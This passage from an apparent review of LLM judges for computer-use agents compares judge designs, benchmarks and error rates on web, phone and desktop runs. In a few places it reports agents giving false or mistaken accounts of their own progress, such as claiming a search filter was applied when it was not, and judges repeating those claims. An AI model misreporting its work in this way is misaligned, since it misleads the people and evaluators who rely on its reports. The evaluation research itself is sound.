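The last row allows up to 192 screenshots, but few runs have more than 48, so the judge sees almost the same screenshots in the last two rows. The loss of three to four points must come mainly from pictures too small to read, rather than from the number of screenshots.

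Adding a text listing of the screen's elements to three full-size screenshots barely changed accuracy, raising Qwen's by 0.3 points and lowering GPT-5-mini's by 0.4. The text is informative, but it mostly repeats what the screenshots show. AndroidArena's text-based judge reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini, and with three of the five models it was the best method on AndroidLab, a set of short runs with a lot of text on screen.

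Giving a judge the agent's own words can raise or lower its accuracy. In the three-screenshot test, they raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points and did nothing for Qwen's. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect may depend on how strong the agent is. On 361 desktop tasks, it compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also received the agent's action history and written responses. The extra text raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7% on runs by a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% on runs by a much weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These differences amount to four or five runs each, but a second test points the same way. The paper's own judge first strips out the agent's plans and keeps only what was on screen and what the agent did. Removing that step lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the strong agent's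 runs and 2.2 points on the weak agent's. A weak agent is wrong about its own progress more often, so its commentary is less reliable evidence.

### Judges that inspect the environment

Choosing better screenshots doesn't help if the deciding fact never appeared on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026), a system for building and checking desktop tasks, addresses this by giving each application a Python module that can query the application's state and return the result as data. An agentic judge looks for the same facts with general tools and chooses what to check.

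Shi and colleagues built AJ-Bench to measure how much this helps. For the file, database and office tasks, they replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the state the agent left behind. The judge then receives tools for reading files, querying the database or operating the desktop. It inspects whatever it chooses, within a turn limit, and returns a verdict. Search tasks have no state to restore, and the judge opens web pages to check the agent's answers. Shi and colleagues ran two models with and without tools, three times each. The table gives average F1 as a percentage.

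| Part of AJ-Bench | GPT-5 mini, no tools | With tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, broad questions | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Search, deep questions | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
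| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average of the seven parts | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both models improved on every part, by about 13 points on average. GPT-5 mini's largest gains were all on office software, while DeepSeek gained most on presentations, then deep search. This average counts each part equally, but office software makes up three of the seven parts and only a fifth of the transcripts. Weighted by transcripts, the gain is about 9.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek.

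A judge that passes everything also gets a misleadingly high F1. The error rates that Shi and colleagues publish imply that successes make up about two thirds of the items in deep search and roughly half in each of the other parts. A judge that passed every run would therefore average an F1 of about 67 on AJ-Bench. Both models scored below that without tools and about 5 and 10 points above it with tools. Those margins are a more sober measure of what the models achieved with tools.

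The tools did more to prevent false fails than false passes. On presentations, GPT-5 mini wrongly failed 67% of the successful runs without tools and 29% with them, while the share of failed runs it passed rose slightly, from 14% to 16%. Even though DeepSeek could open the files and query the databases, it passed 49% of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs. In deep search, the share of failed items it passed rose from 21% without tools to 36% with them. On spreadsheets, however, the share of failed runs that GPT-5 mini passed fell from 37% to 9%.

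The gains on office tasks may be large partly because judges without tools had so little evidence. AJ-Bench stores these runs as raw actions, so those judges probably saw clicks and keystrokes but no screenshots. A judge given a full set of screenshots would have been a stronger baseline.

Tools also don't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three parts of the benchmark, and tools helped in every comparison but one of the 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks. The software around the model also affects the score. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the judge on ReAct, a standard scheme in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on broad search, nearly 10 points lower than with no tools.

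More reasoning effort did not reliably raise judges' scores. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it. Allowing more turns with the tools did raise scores, mostly when the limit had been very low.

Shi and colleagues then sorted DeepSeek's mistakes by cause. It almost never picked the wrong tool. In every part of the benchmark, more than three quarters of its errors came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent was told to move all files with duplicate content to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, saw that copies remained, and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's looser reading as defensible. The run was labeled a failure, though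 many users would have agreed with the judge. In another case, the judge established that a required file did not exist, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. The software that extracts the verdict may have been at fault, and any team that builds a judge should check for this problem.

Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same state every time, which limits what AJ-Bench can test. For the search part, Shi and colleagues left out tasks whose answers change quickly, but network trouble can still affect a judge that has to open live websites. An agentic judge in ordinary use would face all of these problems. Some parts of the benchmark are also small. Text documents have 24 transcripts, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek with tools runs from 64 to 93. That interval reflects only the variation between three repeats, and using a different set of 24 transcripts would add more variation.

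Cui and colleagues provide the comparison with screenshots that AJ-Bench lacks. Their judge, VAGEN, starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict immediately if that evidence is clear. If not, it looks at earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only if those screenshots are also inconclusive. The paper compares VAGEN with several judges that only read, and with ProRe, an earlier judge that acts in the environment. In ProRe, one model decides what to check, a second carries out the checks on the device, and the first then compares the results with the transcript.

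All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows their accuracy on runs by two agents. People labeled the runs on desktop tasks.

| Judge | Desktop, strong agent | Desktop, weak agent | Phone, strong agent | Phone, weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that only reads | 84.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

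Acting in the environment helped in all four columns. The gain from ProRe to VAGEN is clear on the desktop tasks, but on the phone tasks it is only about two runs out of 116. The desktop comparison is slightly unfair to the judges that only read, because the strongest of them saw only the last 15 screenshots, the most that would fit, while the agents could take up to 50 steps.

Removing VAGEN's tools shows more directly what they contribute. Cui and colleagues scored these variants against the benchmark's own test scripts, which reject some correct solutions, and this lowers all the figures. When VAGEN could not act in the environment, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the strong agent's runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the weak agent's. Most of the drop came from losing the ability to operate the interface. Removing only the command line and Python lowered accuracy by about one point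 or less. The version that could not act still did slightly better than a judge given the last 15 screenshots, and it viewed about 5 images per run compared with 14 for that judge.

A judge that acts in the environment must not disturb what it inspects, but Cui and colleagues found that most verification only requires reading from the environment. When they barred the judge VAGEN from changing files or settings, they could run it several times on the same environment without a reset, and a majority vote over those runs was more accurate than a single run.

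### When a longer pipeline is worth it

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against elaborate pipelines for judges that only read. These are their results with GPT-5-mini on the 931 phone runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, last screenshot only | 83.8% | 1,000 |
| Plain judge, up to 48 small screenshots | 90.8% | 3,500 |
| A3, required sub-goals | 78.1% | 18,800 |
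| SPA-Bench, all screenshots with taps marked | 90.6% | 21,900 |
| WebJudge, adapted for phones | 87.6% | 70,700 |

WebJudge used 20 times as many tokens as the plain judge and was 3.1 points less accurate. The sub-goal method did worse than the plain judge with a single screenshot. Across five models and five established methods, the plain judge was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. The single-prompt judge from AgentRewardBench, also a simple design, scored 1.2 points higher than the plain judge with both GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this was within the margin of error.

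Among the four best methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%. Wang and colleagues left out A3's two modes because they performed worst, and when those are included, method matters more than model. A bad design can therefore lower accuracy a lot, but the differences among good designs are small. The plain judge also had an advantage because its makers designed it for phone runs and had to adapt some of the other methods from the web.

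On web tasks, the comparison gave the opposite result. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested judges against human labels on runs by six web agents. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time. A judge given the action log and last screenshot reached 79.5%, and WebVoyager's judge reached 78.7%. On runs by OpenAI's Operator, which often exceeded 100 screenshots, the two simpler judges got worse as the runs grew longer, while WebJudge still did fairly well even at 80 steps.

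Run length probably explains much of the conflict. Selecting the relevant screenshots helps when a run has 100 of them, but most phone runs are short enough for a judge to see every screenshot. The simple judges also differed. WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's reply but not the list of actions, while Wang and colleagues' judge receives the actions but not the reply. Neither study tested Wang and colleagues' judge on very long web runs, so it is still unknown how well a simple judge would do on them.

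Rosset and colleagues provide the best evidence for a long pipeline, because they also ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own judge uses. The table shows the results on two sets of web runs. The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

| Judge, all on GPT-5.2 | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
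|---|---|---|---|
| *140 runs, labelled in-house* | | | |
| WebVoyager | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| *106 runs, labelled by outside annotators* | | | |
| WebVoyager | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed with people more often than the other two judges did on both sets. All three used the same model, so the difference can't be explained by a stronger model. The Universal Verifier's strength is avoiding false passes, but it failed nearly a third of the runs that people counted as successes. On the outside set, WebVoyager's judge made fewer of these mistakes.

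The verifier's margin over the older judges may be smaller on new data. Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the 140 in-house runs, and the people who labelled those runs followed the same principles that the verifier applies. The outside annotators saw the verifier's rubric, without scores, before they decided. The older judges had neither advantage. The outside set also contains few successes. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so a false-fail rate of 31% amounts to about five runs.

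Some of the gain may come from better criteria rather than a longer process. Rosset and colleagues estimate that improving the rubric alone produced about half of the rise in kappa during development. Their early rubrics often contained requirements the user never stated, and an agent could lose points under several criteria for one mistake. A much shorter pipeline could fix both faults.

Running several judges and counting their votes is another way to use more tokens. Wang and colleagues combined all six of their methods on GPT-5-mini. Requiring three votes for a pass gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, close to the plain judge's 88.3% and 95.1%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. Voting therefore mainly trades one kind of error for the other, since requiring more votes passes fewer failed runs but rejects more successful ones.

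Human reviewers can recover good runs that a strict judge rejects. In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked a large collection of human phone demonstrations with a judge tuned to make few false passes. Human reviewers then checked only the runs that the judge had failed. The team kept a run if either the judge or the reviewers approved it, and dropped the remaining 5.3%. Reviewers never saw the runs that the judge had passed, so any false passes stayed in the data. This method saved labour because most of the demonstrations were good. If an agent failed most of its tasks, reviewers would have to check most of its runs.

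## How accurate judges are on web, phone, desktop and tool tasks

None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested on web runs in April 2025 reached 70% precision. The table shows eight of them. The other four saw a screenshot of the final page instead of its text, and their precision was within three points of that of the versions shown. The false-pass rates were calculated from the precision, recall and number of successes in the test set.

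| Design | Judge model | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Single prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Single prompt | Llama 3.3 | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
| Single prompt | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Pan and colleagues, final page described in words | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
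| Pan and colleagues, final screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the table describes the judges of early 2025.

Lù and colleagues write that at 70% precision, "30% of trajectories are erroneously marked as successful". The 30% is a share of the runs a judge passes, not of all runs. The best judge, GPT-4o with a single prompt, passed 351 of the 1,106 test runs, including 106 that had failed. Those 106 were 13% of the failed runs and just under 10% of all test runs. The judge also marked 50 successful runs as failures, so its overall accuracy was 86%.

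### Why precision can't be compared across datasets

Precision depends on how many of the runs succeeded. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-pass rate, then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

In AgentRewardBench's test set, 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded, so b is 26.7%. For the GPT-4o judge, r is 83.1% and f is 13.1%, which gives the published precision of 69.8%. If the same judge graded 1,000 runs at MobileJudgeBench's base rate of 52.8%, it would pass 439 of the 528 successes and 62 of the 472 failures. Its precision would be 439/501, or 88%, even though the judge is no better, because a smaller share of the runs are failures.

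| Base rate | A set with that base rate | Precision of the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14.9% | The WorkArena++ runs in AgentRewardBench | 53% |
| 26.7% | All test runs in AgentRewardBench | 70% |
| 52.8% | MobileJudgeBench | 88% |
| 94.6% | Human phone demonstrations in DigiData, before filtering | 99% |

High precision can mean little when nearly every run is good, as in the last row. Sun and colleagues tuned their DigiData judge to make few false passes, but a judge that approved every demonstration without reading it would have had 94.6% precision.

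A judge's recall and false-pass rate are held constant in the table, but they also vary from one set to another, as the GPT-4o judge's results on the five parts of AgentRewardBench show.

| Part | Kind of task | Base rate | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Everyday websites | 38% | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 29% | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% |
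| WorkArena | Short tasks in business software | 58% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% |
| WorkArena++ | Longer tasks in business software | 15% | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% |
| AssistantBench | Research on the open web | 7% | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% |

The judge has the same precision on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but it passes one in five failed runs on VisualWebArena and only one in 17 on WorkArena++. It also misses nearly half of the successes on WorkArena++. Recall and the false-pass rate are therefore better than precision for comparing judges across datasets, because they don't depend directly on the base rate. The AssistantBench row is based on only eight successful runs.

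### Later judges on the same web runs

Later in 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?* ran WebJudge, the three-step judge that selects relevant screenshots, on AgentRewardBench. Precision rose to 73.7% with GPT-4o, 75.7% with the small WebJudge-7B model choosing the screenshots, and 82.0% with o4-mini. These models are also out of date.

The paper notes that o4-mini's recall was relatively low, and the success rates the paper reports for each agent show how low it was, at least for WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, which account for 934 of the 1,106 runs.

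| Judge, on those 934 runs | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 67% | 81% | 15% | 84% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 10% | 85% |
| WebJudge-7B | 73% | 58% | 8% | 83% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 79% | 48% | 5% | 83% |

Precision improves down the table, but accuracy hardly changes. WebJudge with o4-mini made 71 fewer false passes than the single-prompt judge but 84 more false fails. That tradeoff is good for filtering training data but bad for measuring an agent's success rate.

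The same thing happened with much newer models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) retested judges in November 2026 on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, 32% of them successful. Each judge gave a probability that the run had succeeded, and 0.5 or more counted as a pass. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It doesn't depend on the base rate or the cut-off.

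| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3% | 84% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7% | 84% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 9% | 83% | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2% | 78% | 0.874 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 10% | 84% | 0.921 |
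| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 22% | 82% | 0.887 |

The last two are decision models, which take little compute to run because they return a probability for a fixed question in one pass without generating text. Subramanian found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between pplx-decider and either of the two large models with reasoning.

Opus 5.5 wrongly passed only six of the 200 failed runs, but it also rejected 42 of the 92 successful ones. Its AUROC is the highest in the table, so a cut-off below 0.5 would probably pass many of those successes with only a modest increase in false passes. The cut-off also affects how judges compare. Kev-4B has the best F1 in the table, 75.0%, but its recall fell to 29.3% when Subramanian raised its cut-off to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

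Surprisingly, models a year and a half newer than GPT-4o are no more accurate. The comparison is loose because the 292 runs are a different selection and the newer judges had less evidence. Subramanian cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the final page to 12,000 characters, and supplied no screenshots, although nearly a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena. Errors in the labels also limit the score. Two experts disagreed on 10.7% of the runs they both labelled, so a single expert's labels contain at least 5% errors on average, and a perfect judge would score about 95%. The remaining gap of around 10 points comes from the judges' own mistakes and the missing evidence. Testing current models with the full screenshots would show how much of that gap is due to the missing evidence.

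Judges are far worse at noticing side effects than at deciding success. In the 2025 test, 72 of the 1,106 runs had a side effect. GPT-4o caught 66 of them, but it flagged about 860 runs in total, so its precision was 7.7%. Flagging runs at random would have given 6.5%. In the 2026 retest, the Claude and GPT judges reached F1 scores of 27% to 34% on side effects, based on 19 cases. Judges are much better at detecting repetition, with F1 scores of about 88% already in 2025.

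### Phone tasks

Wang and colleagues tested every combination of six methods and five models on the 931 runs of MobileJudgeBench. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. All five models date from 2025.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, up to 48 screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 84.9% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
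| AgentRewardBench | 89.3% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| SPA-Bench | 89.8% | 90.6% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 85.5% |
| AndroidArena | 87.7% | 88.2% | 83.9% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| A3, required sub-goals | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| A3, final state | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Average | 87.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.1% |

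The least accurate of the 30 judges, A3's final-state mode with GPT-5-mini, had higher precision (90.5%) than the most accurate, the plain judge with Gemini 3 Flash (87.6%). A3 got its high precision by marking 38% of the successful runs as failures. SPA-Bench's method with Qwen erred in the other direction, passing 98.2% of the successful runs but also about 40% of the failed ones.

The base rate of success explains nearly all of the difference between 88% precision on phone runs and 70% on web runs. The plain judge wrongly passed about 14% of failed phone runs with GPT-5-mini and 15% with Gemini, close to the 13% of failed web runs that the GPT-4o judge wrongly passed. The phone judges were better at recognising success, with recall of 95% to 96% against 83% for the web judge.

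Accuracy also varies with the source of the phone tasks. The best judge on each of the six source benchmarks scored between 88.3% (on A3's tasks) and 98.7% (on AndroidLab's, one error in 78 runs). To see whether a good judge on some sources is also good on others, Wang and colleagues picked the most accurate of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark. The chosen judge was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on the sixth benchmark, and never more than 4.5 points less accurate. However, all six sources are phone benchmarks, and the agents were the same four models throughout.

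Moving from web to phone runs is harder for judges. WebJudge-7B, which was trained on web runs, scored 76.3% on MobileJudgeBench, lower than all 30 judges in the table. Even within one kind of device, the choice of tasks can make a judge look more accurate than it is. For its automatic phone benchmark, DigiData keeps only about half of its 309 goals, leaving out those that need a login, location data or manual preparation. A judge's accuracy on the included goals may not hold for the excluded ones.

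### Desktop tasks

In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the best judge agreed with people on about 93% of desktop runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 305 long desktop tasks into about nine subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. For each task, people labelled every step of a run, which took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours.

The judge receives the whole run in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. For every step it answers up to four questions: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could take requests that large, so the September 2026 results cover only the three sizes of that family, Sol, Terra and Luna. The table shows their scores at maximum reasoning effort, and the "Humans" column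 compares two people's labels for the same runs.

| Measure | Humans | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal the step was aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Share of subgoals given the right final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Cost for all 305 tasks | | $250 | $155 | $15 |

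The first four rows give macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" cases. A judge is scored on a question only where it answered the previous one correctly, so the completion scores leave out steps it had already misjudged.

The judges are nearly as good as people at telling whether the agent completed a subgoal, but they are much worse at telling whether a subgoal was possible. People labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, and Sol labelled only 5.1%. A judge that always answered "feasible" would have a macro-F1 of about 46, so Sol's 61.9 is modest. This weakness is a problem for tasks where the agent should report that something can't be done. People also found feasibility harder to judge, since an option can look missing until someone opens the right menu.

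A judge that scores 94% on subgoals can be less accurate on whole tasks, because each task has about nine subgoals. If errors were scattered at random, around 43% of tasks would contain at least one wrong subgoal verdict, compared with around a third for a human judge. The true share is probably lower, because subgoals depend on one another and errors tend to occur in the same tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* also compares the judge's estimate of the share of each task's subgoals that the agent completed with people's estimate. Sol's estimate was off by 7 percentage points on average, and a human judge's by 4.

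More reasoning helped on these long runs, except in judging feasibility. Sol gave 83.8% of subgoals the right final status without reasoning and 94.1% at maximum effort. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 because it called even fewer subgoals infeasible.

### Tool use and code

The file and database parts of AJ-Bench and Mohammadi's simulated support desk are both small sets of tool tasks. Neither provides evidence that tool tasks are easier to judge than web or phone tasks.

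Subramanian's results for code come from finished solutions rather than agent transcripts, and they depend heavily on how the judge is asked. When judges compared two solutions to a programming problem side by side, Opus 5.5 picked the correct one 98% of the time, GPT-5.6 without reasoning 96% and Haiku 5.5 77%. In another test, the judges scored 16 solutions to each of 60 short Python problems, one solution at a time. Opus gave its top score to a correct solution on 82% of problems and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 85%, while a random pick would have been right 59% of the time. With so few problems, the difference between the two models is little evidence that one is the better judge.

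Scoring solutions one at a time is closer to what a judge of agents does, since it normally sees one run without a correct one to compare it with. Giving the judge a known answer can make up for much of this disadvantage. When Subramanian gave decision models a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that includes the programming problems. Without it, none of the 14 had exceeded 85%. Many agent tasks have no single answer that could serve as a reference, but where one exists, including it in the prompt makes the judge's work easier.

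### Model or method

The phone results give the clearest measure of how much the choices of model and method matter. Wang and colleagues divided the variance in their 30 accuracy figures into three parts: differences between the methods' averages, differences between the models' averages, and the remainder, which comes from pairings of model and method that do better or worse than those averages would predict.

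| Methods included | Due to method | Due to model | Due to particular pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Without the two A3 modes | 11% | 49% | 40% |

The two A3 modes were the weakest methods, and dropping them reverses the result, so that accuracy varies more between models than between methods. The averages for all six methods span eight points, from 79.6% to 87.7%, but those for the other four span only three. Dropping A3 also widens the spread among the models, because A3 works especially badly with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini averages 84.5% over all six methods but 88.1% over the other four, well ahead of Qwen's 83.8%.

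Wang and colleagues removed these methods for performing badly, so they present the second row only as a check on the first. Quoting either row alone as the answer would be wrong. The split also depends on which models are in the table. These five are of similar age, and adding one from 2023 would have raised the model's share.

How methods and models are paired accounts for a large part of the variance in both rows. AgentRewardBench's method ranks first of the six with Claude and GLM but fourth with GPT-5-mini. Testing the exact pair one plans to use is therefore safer than combining the best method from one study with the best model from another.

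A newer model is not always a better judge. On the 205 AndroidWorld runs, the plain judge was right 92.2% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 88.8% with the later GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was stricter, with higher precision (93.7% against 86.9%) but much lower recall (75.6% against 93.6%). The benchmark's own hand-written checker agreed with people on 94.6% of these runs, 2.4 points above the GPT-5-mini judge.

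### Failures by stronger agents

A judge's accuracy also depends on which agents it grades, because strong agents tend to fail in ways that are harder to see. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' test of whether judges favour agents built on their own model. The strongest of the four agents, built on GPT-5-mini, succeeded on 78% of its runs. The plain judge, also using GPT-5-mini, passed 37.5% of that agent's failed runs but only 10.7% of the other agents' failed runs. Favouritism may explain some of this gap, but the four judges that used other models also passed the strong agent's failed runs more often, by about 16 percentage points on average.

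The web results fit this pattern. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested WebJudge on six agents in 2025. Four of them succeeded on about 30% of tasks, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 56% and 61%. The published agreement and success rates imply that WebJudge with o4-mini passed about 7% of the weaker four agents' failed runs and about 13% of the stronger two's. Its agreement with people fell only slightly, from 87% on the weaker agents to 83% on the stronger ones, partly because it was better at recognising the stronger agents' successes. For a judge that saw only the last screenshot and the list of actions, agreement fell from 84% to 71%.

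These studies cover only three strong agents, and Operator's very long runs may explain some of the effect. Still, a judge validated on last year's agents may pass a larger share of failures by this year's agents, and its precision can stay high even then. On the GPT-5-mini agent's runs, the plain judge's precision is about 90%, even though it passed more than a third of the failures.

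## Why judges misread long transcripts

Strong agents produce failures that look like successes, but judges also pass failed runs in which the mistake is obvious to a person. Lù and colleagues reviewed their GPT-4o judge's errors on web runs and described four common kinds, all false passes. They give one example of each kind but don't report how often each occurs.

### Failed web runs that the judge passed

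An agent can misread the screen and pass its mistake on to the judge. One user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column of a grid. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this item was in the second row. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed that the agent had reached the correct page.

An agent can also claim something that never happened, as in the search-filter run, where the judge repeated the agent's false claim as fact.

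In the cereal run, the judge missed the instruction to buy the box. The agent had told the user only that it had found the cheapest cereal, so the judge made up the purchase.

Judges also sometimes misunderstand an action. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user wanted the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a nearby park. The agent reached a screen showing the answer, but then used the command for reporting a task as impossible, so the user never got a reply. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was in the screenshot, but wrongly passed the run.

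Hiding the agent's reasoning might have prevented the judge's errors about the grid and the filter, but it would not have prevented those about the cereal and the travel time, which the judge made on its own.

A judge that summarizes a run before grading it can add further mistakes. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a judge that picks the best of several attempts at a desktop task by comparing step-by-step summaries written by a vision model. After people allowed for faults in the benchmark's checkers, the judge had chosen wrongly on 12 of the 159 tasks where the choice mattered. Eight of those errors came from false details in the summaries, for instance where the vision model had misread small text. In the other four, one part of the agent had made changes by running code, and another part, working through the screen, had overwritten them. The judge preferred these failed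 runs, which had long, detailed summaries, to runs where the code had done the whole job in one step.

### Phone runs that defeat nearly every method

Wang and colleagues counted the causes of wrong verdicts on phone runs. They selected the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, once with GPT-5-mini as the judge model and once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and sorted them by cause. They had adapted the five methods from existing benchmarks, and they left out their own plain judge. Two raters who independently sorted a sample of 30 runs agreed on 29.

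| Cause | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False fails* | | | |
| Fixing on the last frame | The agent created a folder, then moved to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | Told to "start chatting", the agent opened a new conversation, but the judges expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible change | The agent added songs to a queue through a menu and never opened the queue | 7 | 1 |
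| No visible confirmation | The agent made a profile private, but no screenshot shows the setting switched on | 2 | 1 |
| *False passes* | | | |
| Ignored constraint | The task asked for the nearest parking lot, and the judges accepted any parking lot | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent typed a note but never saved it | 5 | 27 |
| Screen that merely looks right | The screen resembled the goal, and the judges did not check the answer itself | 8 | 17 |
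| Total | | 48 | 78 |

Two of the five methods receive only the last screenshot, so it is unsurprising that they missed the new folder. But this set includes only runs on which at least four methods fail, so at least two of the three methods with evidence from the whole run also missed it. More screenshots reduce errors on average, but a judge can still overlook the relevant one.

Some of the false fails are debatable. The benchmark counts a task to "start chatting" as complete once a conversation is open, but the judges expected a message to be sent, and many people would agree with them. Part of this category therefore reflects vague instructions rather than poor reading.

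Desktop runs show similar problems. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several Windows programs, a judge and two human annotators checked 518 intermediate goals and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. Overlapping windows caused many of the remaining errors. The judge wrongly passed goals when the list of actions suggested success but another window hid the real state. It wrongly failed goals when the agent had reached them and then minimised the window.

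Small errors on the parts of a task add up over the whole, as with the subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro*. *OpenComputer* compared an AI judge and a hard-coded checker with human verdicts on 120 desktop runs. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual requirements but on only 95 of the 120 tasks (79%). The checker agreed on 97.3% of the requirements and 113 tasks (94%). The judge sometimes saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest.

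### Strict judges and lenient judges

On these hard phone runs, the two models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini made 48 errors (30 false fails and 18 false passes), while Qwen made 78 (7 false fails and 71 false passes). The overlap between the two sets of errors suggests that combining a strict judge with a lenient one is not a good way to cancel their errors.

Only 22 runs appear in both sets, 17 of them false passes and 5 false fails. Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that these 22 runs are ambiguous. But they include 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 false passes, so Qwen would have caught almost none of those errors. The next table shows how simple combinations would perform if each model were a single judge that erred only on its own hard runs.

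| Rule | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen alone | 71 | 7 |
| Pass a run only if both pass it | 17 | 32 |
| Pass a run if either passes it | 72 | 5 |

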